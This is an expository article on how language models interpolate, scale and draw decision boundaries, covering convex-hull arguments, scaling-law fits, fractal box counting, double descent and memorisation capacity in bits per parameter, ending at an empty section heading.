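# Scaling, interpolation and fractal decision boundaries in large language models

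## What do interpolation, scaling, decision boundary and fractal mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by running such a program repeatedly, adding one piece each time. People often say that these models interpolate between the examples in their training text, and do so better as they grow. Some add that the borders between one answer and another are irregular, or even fractal. These terms come from mathematics but have picked up extra meanings. "Interpolation" alone has three, and a model can interpolate in one sense but not in another.

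### From text to a choice of token

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Byte-pair encoding, a common way of making them, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc. The most frequent pair is ab, so it is replaced by a new symbol d, giving dcddc. Then dc is replaced by e, giving ede. On a large body of English, the same procedure gives most common words their own token. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) puts its size at roughly 100,000 to 200,000 for the largest models of 2025.

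A neural network computes with numbers, so a language model stores a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and looks it up whenever the token appears. The embedding is a position in a space with many dimensions. Press gives rough figures of about 4,000 dimensions for a small model and 16,000 to 20,000 for the largest models of 2025. Training adjusts these positions along with the network's other parameters. Tokens with similar meanings often end up near each other, but Baptista and colleagues point out that training does not guarantee this.

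The network passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design in which the calculation at each position draws on the positions before it. Out of the last layer comes a single vector $h$ for the end of the text, and the model converts $h$ into one score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

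$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/\tau}}$$

The user sets the constant $\tau$, the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. The loss measures the remaining prediction error as the average of $-\log p$ over the actual next tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each.

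Next-token prediction can be seen as a classification task. A network that recognises handwritten digits maps 784 pixel values to one of ten labels, and a language model maps a sequence of embeddings to one of many thousands of tokens. To write a whole answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The simplest method is greedy decoding, which picks the highest-scoring token every time. The main alternative draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B 0.4, but the best continuation after A has probability 0.5 and the best one after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text of probability 0.30, while starting with B would have given 0.36. But with greedy decoding the same prompt always leads to the same token, apart from rounding differences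 in the hardware, so one can ask where in the space of prompts the answer changes.

### Three senses of interpolation

In everyday use, interpolation means working out what lies between the examples one already has. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) starts from this sense. Machine learning researchers still use this vague sense, along with two precise definitions of it that are incompatible with each other.

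In the fitting sense, a model interpolates when it reproduces every training example exactly, with zero training error. In the geometric sense, it interpolates when the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. An input $x$ lies in the hull exactly when it equals a weighted average $\sum_i a_i x_i$ of the training inputs, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The model extrapolates when the input lies outside the hull. In the loose sense, a model interpolates when it answers a new input by blending what it learned from similar examples.

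Three training points are enough to show how these senses of interpolation differ. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1 and 2, with target values 0, 1 and 0. The least-squares line is flat at height 1/3 and misses all three points, so it does not interpolate in the fitting sense. Its prediction at 1.5 is still interpolation in the geometric sense, because 1.5 lies between 0 and 2. The parabola $2x - x^2$ passes through all three points, so it interpolates in the fitting sense, but its prediction of −15 at an input of 5 is extrapolation in the geometric sense. A third method averages the values of the two nearest training points, giving the nearer one more weight. Its prediction at 2.1 is interpolation in the loose sense, even though 2.1 lies just outside the hull of the training inputs.

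Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) warn readers near the start of *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that they mean the geometry of the data, not zero training loss, because the two senses are often confused. The geometric sense does not involve the model. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) notes that a training set has a convex hull whether or not anything fits it. Whether a point is inside the hull also doesn't determine how hard it is to predict. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes how a point slightly outside the hull but close to known examples can be easier than a point inside it where examples are sparse. It adds that predictions outside the hull are less reliable in most practical settings.

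Ord uses "extrapolation" only for points outside the hull that one can reach by continuing in directions in which the training data already vary, and he coins "hyperpolation" for all other points outside it. Balestriero and colleagues follow the more usual practice of calling both extrapolation. For a language model, one can define the hull in the space of token embeddings or in the space of vectors at any later layer. The choice matters less than one might hope, because new points hardly ever land inside the hull in spaces of more than about a hundred dimensions.

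Most people who say that a language model "just interpolates" mean it in the loose sense. This sense is the hardest to test because it is a claim about how the model arrives at its answer, which neither the training error nor the position of the input can show.

### Scaling laws

That models improve as they grow is a much better-defined claim. When researchers add parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, the loss on unseen text falls along a regular curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives its basic form, here with $N$ for the number of parameters:

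$$L(N) = L_\infty + A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Researchers fit the positive constants $A$ and $\alpha$ to measured losses, and $L_\infty$ is a floor on the loss. The same form applies when the amount of training data or computation replaces $N$. The floor exists because text is not fully predictable. After "She opened the", the words "door", "window" and "letter" are all reasonable, so even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability among them.

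The exponent $\alpha$ fixes how much a bigger model buys. Multiply $N$ by $k$, and the part of the loss above the floor shrinks to $k^{-\alpha}$ of what it was. The best-known fit, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which usually goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla, gives parameters and data a term each:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) interprets the terms as the entropy of natural text (its inherent unpredictability), the extra loss from having a finite model and the extra loss from training on finite data. The fitted exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, according to *Predict before you train* (2026). Doubling the parameters therefore reduces the second term to 79% of its value and leaves the third unchanged. Halving the second term takes nearly eight times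 as many parameters, and halving the third takes about twelve times as much data.

Taking logarithms of the basic law gives $\log(L - L_\infty) = \log A - \alpha \log N$, a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. This requires subtracting the floor $L_\infty$, which is not known in advance, and many studies leave it out. In a survey of laws for compute, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all fits without it give an exponent near 0.05, at which halving the loss would take about a million times the computation. For one published curve, the same survey gets 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a similar gap, nearly a factor of two, for six models of the open Pythia family. So a difference between two papers' exponents may come entirely from how each handled the floor. The slope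 also varies between experimental regimes, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model, not a theorem.

A scaling law describes an average over a lot of text, so it doesn't show which answers change as a model grows. The curve could fall because the model gets better at blending similar examples, or because it improves in quite different ways.

### Decision boundaries

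The decision boundary between two tokens, such as "yes" and "no", is the set of inputs at which they tie for the highest score. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes this condition for tokens $m$ and $n$ as $p_m = p_n \geq p_o$ for every other token $o$. The inequality excludes ties for second place, which don't affect which token ranks first. The model's whole decision boundary is the union of the boundaries between all pairs of tokens. Changing the temperature does not move it, because dividing all the scores by the same number preserves every tie.

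The last step of the calculation is simple enough to show where any complexity must come from. Each score is a linear function of the final vector, $z_m = w_m \cdot h + b_m$, so a tie between $m$ and $n$ means

$$(w_m - w_n)\cdot h + (b_m - b_n) = 0$$

This is the equation of a flat plane (a hyperplane, in many dimensions), so every piece of the boundary is flat in the space of final vectors. Any folds or breaks in the boundary in input space come from the layers that turn the prompt into $h$.

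Liang and colleagues extend the definition from single tokens to whole answers, where the two most probable sequences must have equal probability. Qwen-3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and handles sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{169,790}$ possible outputs. That is too many to compare, so the paper's practical method uses a limited sample of answers to each prompt.

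Real prompts, however, consist of tokens, and each token has one embedding. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each position in the prompt can hold one of 100,000 isolated points in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the rest of that space corresponds to no text. An exact tie at one of these points would be a coincidence, so a boundary drawn through the continuous space runs almost entirely between the prompts that somebody could type.

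In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, "Are ★ red?", where ★ was a point on the straight line from the embedding of "apples" to that of "bananas". As the point moved along the line, the answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". The two answers were equally likely at a point between the embeddings that matches no known token. The model still treated points between the two as some kind of fruit, and when asked for the most common colour of ★, Llama 3 and several other models answered "green" for part of the line.

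Engineers sometimes use such points when they train a continuous prompt, a short sequence of vectors that steers a frozen model and need not match any words. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) studies what happens when one translates these vectors back into their nearest tokens. The exact course of the boundary matters for a continuous prompt, but for someone typing text, it matters only whether two similar prompts lie on opposite sides. Users could not observe how intricate the boundary is in a gap that contains no text prompt.

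### Irregular, fragmented and fractal

The boundaries that researchers have drawn for language models often look ragged, and "fractal" is a tempting word for them. It has a stricter meaning. A fractal has detail that continues at ever finer scales, and the usual evidence is a box-counting dimension that is not a whole number. To find the dimension of a shape, lay a grid of boxes with side $\varepsilon$ over it, count the boxes $n(\varepsilon)$ that the shape touches, and watch how the count grows as the boxes shrink:

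$$\dim = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\log n(\varepsilon)}{\log (1/\varepsilon)}$$

A straight line of length 1 touches about $1/\varepsilon$ boxes of side $\varepsilon$, so its dimension is 1. A filled square touches about $1/\varepsilon^2$, so its dimension is 2. The Koch curve has a dimension between the two. Its construction starts with a straight segment of length 1 and replaces the middle third with two sides of an equilateral triangle, which leaves four segments a third as long. Each of those segments is then replaced in the same way, and the process repeats forever. After $k$ rounds there are $4^k$ segments of length $3^{-k}$. Covering the curve therefore takes $4^k$ boxes of side $3^{-k}$, up to a constant factor that drops out in the limit, so the dimension is $\log 4 / \log 3$, or about 1.26.

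Fractal and fragmented are different properties of a boundary. A checkerboard of a thousand by a thousand squares divides the plane into a million regions, but the boundary between black and white is not fractal. It has dimension 1, because any box much smaller than a square meets at most a few straight edges. The Koch snowflake, made of three Koch curves joined end to end, has a fractal boundary that separates just two regions, inside and outside. A boundary that merely has some bumps and corners is irregular, but it need not be fractal or fragmented.

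The checkerboard also shows why a single magnification can't establish that a boundary is fractal. When the boxes used for counting are larger than the squares, every box contains some boundary, so the count grows as if the dimension were 2. When the boxes are much smaller than the squares, the count grows as if the dimension were 1. A line fitted across both ranges will have a slope in between, so the checkerboard will look fractal. Noise can create the same impression. If the model draws its tokens at random, neighbouring points in a picture can get different answers by chance, and a second run will produce different speckles.

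Physicists met this problem long ago. In *Randomness and Apparent Fractality* (1996), Lidar, Malcai and colleagues scattered short rods at random along a line, a pattern with no fractal structure, and applied ordinary box counting. When the rods covered a tenth of the line or less, the plot of box count against box size on logarithmic axes looked acceptably straight over one to two decades (factors of ten in box size). Their formula gives a slope in the middle of that range of about 0.39 when the rods cover a tenth of the line and 0.14 when they cover a hundredth, so the apparent dimension depends on how crowded the line is. It appears only at box sizes between the length of a rod and the typical gap between rods. Outside that range the slope returns to 1, as Hamburger, Biham and Avnir derive in detail in *Apparent Fractality Emerging from Models of Random Distributions*. Lidar and colleagues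 also collected measured fractal dimensions from a volume on fractals in physics, and most of those measurements rested on a range no wider than the one to two decades seen with the rods.

*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) shows what a stronger case requires, though it studies a different kind of boundary from the ones above. This boundary separates the settings at which training a small network succeeds from those at which it diverges. For each zoom, Sohl-Dickstein made around 50 images, doubling the magnification each time, and ran a box count on each image. He found fractal structure over more than ten decades of scale. The zooms end at the magnification where rounding errors in 64-bit numbers become visible.

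## Do new prompts fall between the training examples?

In the geometric sense, a prompt falls between the training examples when it lies inside their convex hull. Most research on this question uses images, because every image in a dataset has the same number of pixels, so each image is a point in the same space. Almost no new image lies inside the hull. This result has little bearing on whether neural networks interpolate in the loose sense of the word, and it is hard to apply to text.

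### Why new points land outside the hull

An input lies outside the hull if there is even one direction in which it goes farther than every training input. More dimensions mean more directions, so the training set has to grow very quickly to keep new points inside. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about $N$ random points, spread uniformly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. In the form they give it, the probability that a new point lies inside the hull behaves as follows when $d$ is large:

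$$P(\text{inside}) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d \end{cases}$$

For 100 dimensions, the threshold is $2^{50}/100$, or about 11 trillion points. For the 4,000 dimensions of a small language model's embeddings, it is about $10^{598}$.

Even these numbers are far too low for a typical new point. Bárány and Füredi's threshold is for at least one of the $N$ points to lie inside the hull of the rest, and the first point to do so will be unusually central. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, half of the volume is beyond 99.3% of the radius. If a new point is at distance $r$ from the centre of a ball of radius 1, the hyperplane through that point, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off a cap on the side away from the centre. If the cap contains no training point, the new point is outside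 the hull. The cap fits inside a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so it holds at most a fraction $(1-r^2)^{d/2}$ of the volume. With $d = 100$ and $r = 0.993$, that is about $10^{-93}$. The training set would need around $10^{93}$ points before one was likely to fall in the cap.

Real data do not fill a ball. Images and sentences probably vary in far fewer ways than their raw dimensions suggest, but this low intrinsic dimension doesn't make interpolation likely if the data manifold is curved. A circle is one-dimensional, yet a new point on it always lies outside the convex hull of the other points, because the straight line between two neighbours passes inside the circle. Balestriero and colleagues simulated a one-dimensional path that bends through all the available dimensions, and the number of points needed for interpolation still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.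 When they confined the data to a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding more dimensions around it made no difference. The number of points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

An earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), uses the same definition and makes the same basic observation that, for data of high intrinsic dimension, generalising requires extrapolation.

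### How far outside the images lie

Balestriero and colleagues then tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (about a million larger photographs). They cut a patch from the centre of each image, or shrank the whole image, and measured the share of test images that lay inside the hull of the training images. That share fell exponentially as they kept more pixels, and became negligible well before they reached the full image.

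Networks don't classify raw pixels directly, so the hull might matter in the space of features that a network has learned. To check, the team passed the images through ResNet-18, a common image network that turns each one into 512 numbers, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. The share of test images inside the hull was:

| Images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
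| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The shares inside the hull cannot be higher in the full 512 dimensions, since dropping coordinates can move a point into the hull but never out of it. The formula for the ball gives a requirement of only about 1,100 points in 30 dimensions, but the training sets had between 50,000 and a million images, so the formula is a poor guide to how much data one would need in practice.

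*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) measured the distance from each test image to the nearest point of the training set's convex hull. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 (the ten-class version of CIFAR) was outside the hull. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units from it, in a space where two training images are on average 4,838 units apart and the hull is 13,621 units across. The follow-up paper, *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, gives the full range of distances as 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. Random points would be much farther away, so the test images are near the hull because they resemble the training images. The test images were also outside the hull in the 64-dimensional feature space near the end of a trained network.

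Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training set. The distance still matters, because moving the test images into the hull made them harder to classify. The nearest point in the hull is a blend of training images (26 of them in one example) and usually looks vague. According to the follow-up paper, a network that correctly classified more than 90% of the original test images was right on only 33% of these blends.

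### Nearness instead of the hull

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometry but rejects the conclusion that networks extrapolate. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer. He then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to reconstruct those numbers after passing them through a narrow middle layer. A middle layer of four or eight numbers was enough to keep the original network's accuracy. In spaces with so few dimensions, nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training images.

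The two results are compatible because a curved compression can change which points lie inside the hull. If you cut the circle open and unroll it into a line, a new point that was outside the hull now lies between its neighbours. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this argument. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others, and flattened them into two dimensions with eight popular methods. The flattened versions did not preserve which points were outside the hull. Unrolling may still be reasonable if the network uses position along the curve, but then whether a point is inside the hull depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the data.

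Bonnasse-Gahot's second experiment is more informative because, with a middle layer of 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare the two halves. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would be right, while being inside the hull had no consistent effect across datasets and networks. Networks were prone to misclassify test images far from all training images, even inside the hull, and usually classified close ones correctly, even outside it. The link between distance and error was also stronger in the more accurate networks. The pattern broke down only for some measures of distance in the simplest networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway.

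Balestriero and colleagues agree with Bonnasse-Gahot that the convex hull is a bad indicator of performance, and they ask for a better geometric definition of interpolation. The remaining dispute is whether a network that does well near its training data, and worse farther away, is interpolating. Bonnasse-Gahot thinks this is what the word should mean.

### Choosing a space for text

All of these experiments used images. Text is more awkward, partly because prompts differ in length and so don't lie in the same space. If we compare only prompts of $T$ tokens and write each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, then every prompt that isn't an exact copy of a training text is outside the hull, whatever the training data. To prove this, we can score each training text by the number of positions at which it has the same token as the new prompt. The new prompt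 would score $T$, but every training text scores at most $T - 1$, and so does any weighted average of them. The same holds for sequences of embeddings, provided that no token's embedding lies inside the hull of the other tokens' embeddings.

We can just as easily get the opposite answer, that nearly every new prompt is inside the convex hull of the training examples, if we describe each prompt only by its length and the share of its words that are nouns. Neither answer helps us predict how a model will perform.

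People nevertheless use the hull to argue both that language models extrapolate and that they fail outside it. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (Cao, 2025) describes the models as extrapolation machines and attributes both their made-up references and their successes to extrapolation. But it mostly uses the term in an older statistical sense, predicting the next value in a series, which every language model does by design. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) treats the hull in embedding space as the limit of what a language model can do, and predicts catastrophic failure on tasks outside it. Its example is an electrical short-circuit experiment for which a model produced badly wrong data. But if nearly all new prompts are outside the hull, this criterion wrongly predicts failure on the many that models answer correctly. It is more plausible when the inputs are a few physical settings,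 such as voltage and temperature, because the hull could then contain many new cases.

Nearness on the data manifold can replace the hull only if the data lie on a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether the tokens of four open models do. Around each token, they counted how many others lie within distance $r$. On a smooth surface of dimension $k$, the count grows like $r^k$, so a plot on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope $k$. A significant bend in the line counts against a smooth surface. They found such bends at 33 to 68 tokens per model, about one token in a thousand. That is enough to reject a single gently curved surface for the whole vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether the surface is smooth around most tokens, since a token that passes the test may still be irregular. The estimated dimension also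 varied widely. In Mistral 7B it was 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter. These results are for single tokens, and the vectors that a model computes for whole prompts could be arranged more regularly.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines extrapolation by a distance $\delta$ from the set of training sequences, rather than by a hull or manifold. It examines how badly a model that is perfect on that set could do on any sequence within $\delta$. This uncertainty is zero at $\delta = 0$ and cannot decrease as $\delta$ grows. Extrapolation is then a matter of degree, which fits Bonnasse-Gahot's findings better than a yes-or-no definition. The choice of distance measure still matters, because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" are close by a count of changed tokens but far apart in meaning.

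### Inputs that no text could produce

Researchers can also feed a model inputs that lie between tokens, such as the point between "apples" and "bananas" from the first section. If the training data contain both versions of the sentence, this artificial input is inside the hull in embedding space, even though no text could produce it. Ordinary new sentences are mostly outside the hull.

Marro and colleagues tried two kinds of artificial input on six open models, with no change to the weights. In the first, they altered how long a token lasts. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each earlier token a score $s_k$ and averages information from those tokens with weights that depend on the scores. The team multiplied each token's contribution by a duration $d_k$, normally 1:

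$$w_k = \frac{d_k\, e^{s_k}}{\sum_j d_j\, e^{s_j}}$$

The researchers also moved the tokens' positions closer together to match the shorter durations. When they asked Llama 3 how many fruits the sentence "apple apple apple apple" mentions, its most likely answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1 as the durations shrank. Over 200 counting tasks, the models gave nearly three times as many different answers as they would have if duration had no effect. The effect was much weaker in Mistral and the first Gemma model than in the other four. When the researchers shortened the duration of the 13 in "24 and 13", Llama 2 changed the first digit of the sum from 3 to 2, as if it were adding a one-digit number.

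The paper presents these results as evidence that models represent language as continuous. Part of the effect follows from the formula, though. If the scores are equal, four tokens at half duration carry the same total weight as two at full duration, so a model that counts by weight will count two apples. Surprisingly, the rest of the network handles fractional tokens well even though it was never trained on them.

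The second kind of input lies between two tokens. For 50 pairs of similar objects, the team wrote questions such as "Can apples be eaten raw?" and moved from one object's version to the other's in 40 steps. If the model simply blended its two answers, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should each stay between their values at the two ends. In 21% of cases, at least one of them left its range by five percentage points or more. The share varied by model, from 10% for Gemma 2 to 32% for Llama 3. The team concluded that a simple interpolation-based model cannot explain this.

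That is too strong, because averaging scores is different from averaging probabilities. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, works out what happens if a network preserves a blend perfectly up to its last layer. With weight $w$ on input A and $1-w$ on input B, the softmax gives

$$q_w(y) \propto q_A(y)^{w}\, q_B(y)^{1-w}$$

Suppose that A gives "yes" a probability of 0.40, "they" 0.59 and "it" 0.01, and that B gives "yes" 0.40, "they" 0.01 and "it" 0.59. Halfway between them, "yes" rises to 0.72, because A makes "it" very unlikely and B makes "they" very unlikely. The probability of "yes" is then higher than at either A or B, even though the network only blends the two. This could explain some or all of the 21%.

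In Backour's experiments, trained models mostly didn't preserve the mixture, which is a larger problem for blending. He built vectors that were half one word and a quarter each of two others, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", and asked for the colour. A proportional blend would give 50% red, but the models gave 99.5% on average. He then made mixtures of two words and measured how far each mixture's hidden state lay along the line from one word's state to the other's. If a model keeps the mixture intact, giving the second word a weight of 30% moves the state 30% of the way. Such a model scores 1 on his scale, and one that jumps from one word to the other at the halfway point scores 0. On 1,000 mixtures, the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) scored 0.63 and the largest (27 billion) scored 0.13. Three Gemma 4 models showed the same decline with size. Untrained copies with random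 weights scored much higher, between 0.57 and 0.82, so training causes most of the collapse.

This is compatible with the smooth transitions that Marro and colleagues saw. Their measure of steepness, which would be 1 for a change spread evenly along the line, averaged 6.2. The output is continuous, but most of the change happens in a short stretch. So at least for straight-line blends of two token embeddings, a trained model behaves more like a classifier choosing one of the tokens than like a mixer.

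### The direct-fit account

The idea that models blend similar examples doesn't depend on straight lines between embeddings, or on hulls. Its strongest version is the "direct fit" account, which Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein put forward in *Direct Fit to Nature*, a 2020 article about brains and artificial networks. They argue that a network with enough parameters and a dense enough sample of the world can do well by fitting the sample and filling in between neighbouring cases, without discovering the simple rules that generated the data. For example, a network trained on thousands of points on a sine curve between 0 and 10 can predict the value at 4.5 without having learned that the curve repeats, but it would need to have learned the rule to predict the value at 50 reliably.

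The interpolation account explains why networks need so much data and why more data helps. It also predicts Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that errors become more common away from the training examples. For language models, it attributes much of their ability to answer new questions to the size of the training set, because a question that looks new to the person asking it may closely resemble thousands of passages in the training text.

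Some tasks are hard to explain as interpolation between training examples. One is deciding whether a string of twenty 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. Changing any one digit flips the answer, so all twenty of a string's nearest neighbours have the opposite answer. A program that blends those neighbours' answers will be wrong every time. If a network gives the right answer for strings it has never seen, it must be doing something other than blending neighbours in the space of strings.

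Any network that solves the task has probably learned an internal space in which all the even strings are close together, and interpolates there. But defending the interpolation account this way leaves it explaining almost nothing, because the hard part is computing that space, and blending doesn't explain how the network does it. One can describe any success after the fact as interpolation in a suitable space.

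Direct fit is therefore testable only if researchers fix a measure of distance before they look at the results. Direct fit would be undermined if accuracy stayed level as questions moved further from the training data by that measure, provided the far questions were no easier than the near ones. Checking this requires either access to the training text or tests under a known distribution shift. A steady decline with distance would fit the account but wouldn't prove it, since a network that had learned a slightly wrong rule could also get worse further from its examples.

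## When does a model store its examples, and when does it generalise from them?

The direct-fit account assumes a network with enough parameters to fit its whole sample. If the fit is exact, training error is zero and the network interpolates in the fitting sense. Small networks trained on images often reach zero training error, but a large language model almost certainly doesn't during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, because the text contains hundreds of times more information than the parameters can hold.

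### Double descent

Statistics textbooks used to teach that a model with zero training error has learned the noise in its data and will predict badly. On this view, test error follows a U-shape as a model gains parameters, falling while the model learns real patterns and rising once it starts to fit noise.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that for many methods the U is only the first part of the test error curve. In one experiment, they trained only the last layer of a simple network on 10,000 MNIST digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the network could first fit every digit but its predictions were useless. With more features the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U, a pattern called double descent.

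At the threshold there is essentially one way to fit the data, and it reproduces every error in them. Beyond the threshold many settings fit equally well, and training tends to find one with small coefficients, which usually gives a smoother function. Belkin and colleagues fitted two curves exactly through the same ten points, one using 40 features and the other 4,000. The curve with 4,000 features was smoother, and the overall size of its coefficients, suitably scaled, was about 159, compared with about 695 for the curve with 40.

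Linear regression is one of the cleanest cases in which mathematicians can calculate the peak, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes. Let $\gamma$ be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the target values. For a large problem with independent inputs of equal variance, the noise adds the following to the test error:

$$\text{variance} = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma < 1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \text{if } \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

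This is $9\sigma^2$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $10\sigma^2$ at $\gamma = 1.1$, but only $\sigma^2$ at $\gamma = 2$. More parameters don't always reduce the error, because past the threshold the fit with the smallest coefficients also understates the true pattern, and that part of the error grows with $\gamma$.

In 2019 Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes one of their experiments, in which they trained ResNet-18 networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes, with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. A peak in test error appeared as the networks grew, and also as a single network trained for longer. The peak lies where a model can barely fit its training data, so adding data can push a model into the peak and make its predictions worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear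 Regression* (2019) demonstrates this in the linear case. Double descent also occurs outside deep learning, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades, to work by Opper.

Much of the peak seems to come from relying on one arbitrary fit. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, where the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.303. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.659 because their predictions were confident and wrong. An average over eight training runs had a loss of 2.303, but those runs also used a different algorithm that adds noise. Averaging 32 or more ordinary networks removed the rise in error near the threshold when 20% of the labels were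 random, but averaging 16 did not remove the rise in loss when all the labels were random.

So far, a full theory exists only for simple models such as linear regression, not for deep networks, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

### Counting memorised bits

Low training error could mean that a model has stored its examples or that it has learned what they have in common. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by means of compression. A program that gives a text probability $p$ can encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a better predictor gives a shorter code. If a model can encode one of its training texts in fewer bits than a good general model of the language needs, the saving is information about that particular text. With $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the general model, their estimate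 comes to

$$\text{memorised bits}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If the general model gives a passage a probability of $2^{-100}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-60}$, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. If the trained model gives the passage no higher a probability than the general model does, the count is zero. This comparison avoids counting general ability as memorisation. For example, a model that correctly answers "What is $2^{100}$?" may have seen the question in training, but if the general model can also do the arithmetic, the answer adds little or nothing to the count.

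To measure the most a model can store, the researchers trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and trained for a million steps. As the researchers added sequences, the amount of stored information rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 sequences. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data.

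The team then switched to web text, in 64-token passages with all duplicates removed. On small datasets the models mostly memorised. Loss on new text got worse as the dataset approached the models' capacity, then dropped rapidly once the dataset contained more information than the models could hold. This is double descent with a growing dataset instead of a growing model, and the threshold is measured in bits rather than examples. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between examples to save space, and that generalisation consists of this sharing. The timing fits that explanation, but the experiment doesn't test the mechanism separately.

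Other teams have measured lower capacities. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer models on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), showing each fact up to 40,000 times. Capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, counting every parameter. This limit is consistent with their main result, that the number of facts a model could learn grew exponentially with its width, because the table of token embeddings also grows with the number of names. The model that learned 49,920 facts had only 4,617 parameters in its layers, but about 316,000 more in that table.

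*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random binary sequences. Differences in training probably explain some of the spread. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but 1 bit after 100.

### Can a pretrained model fit its whole corpus?

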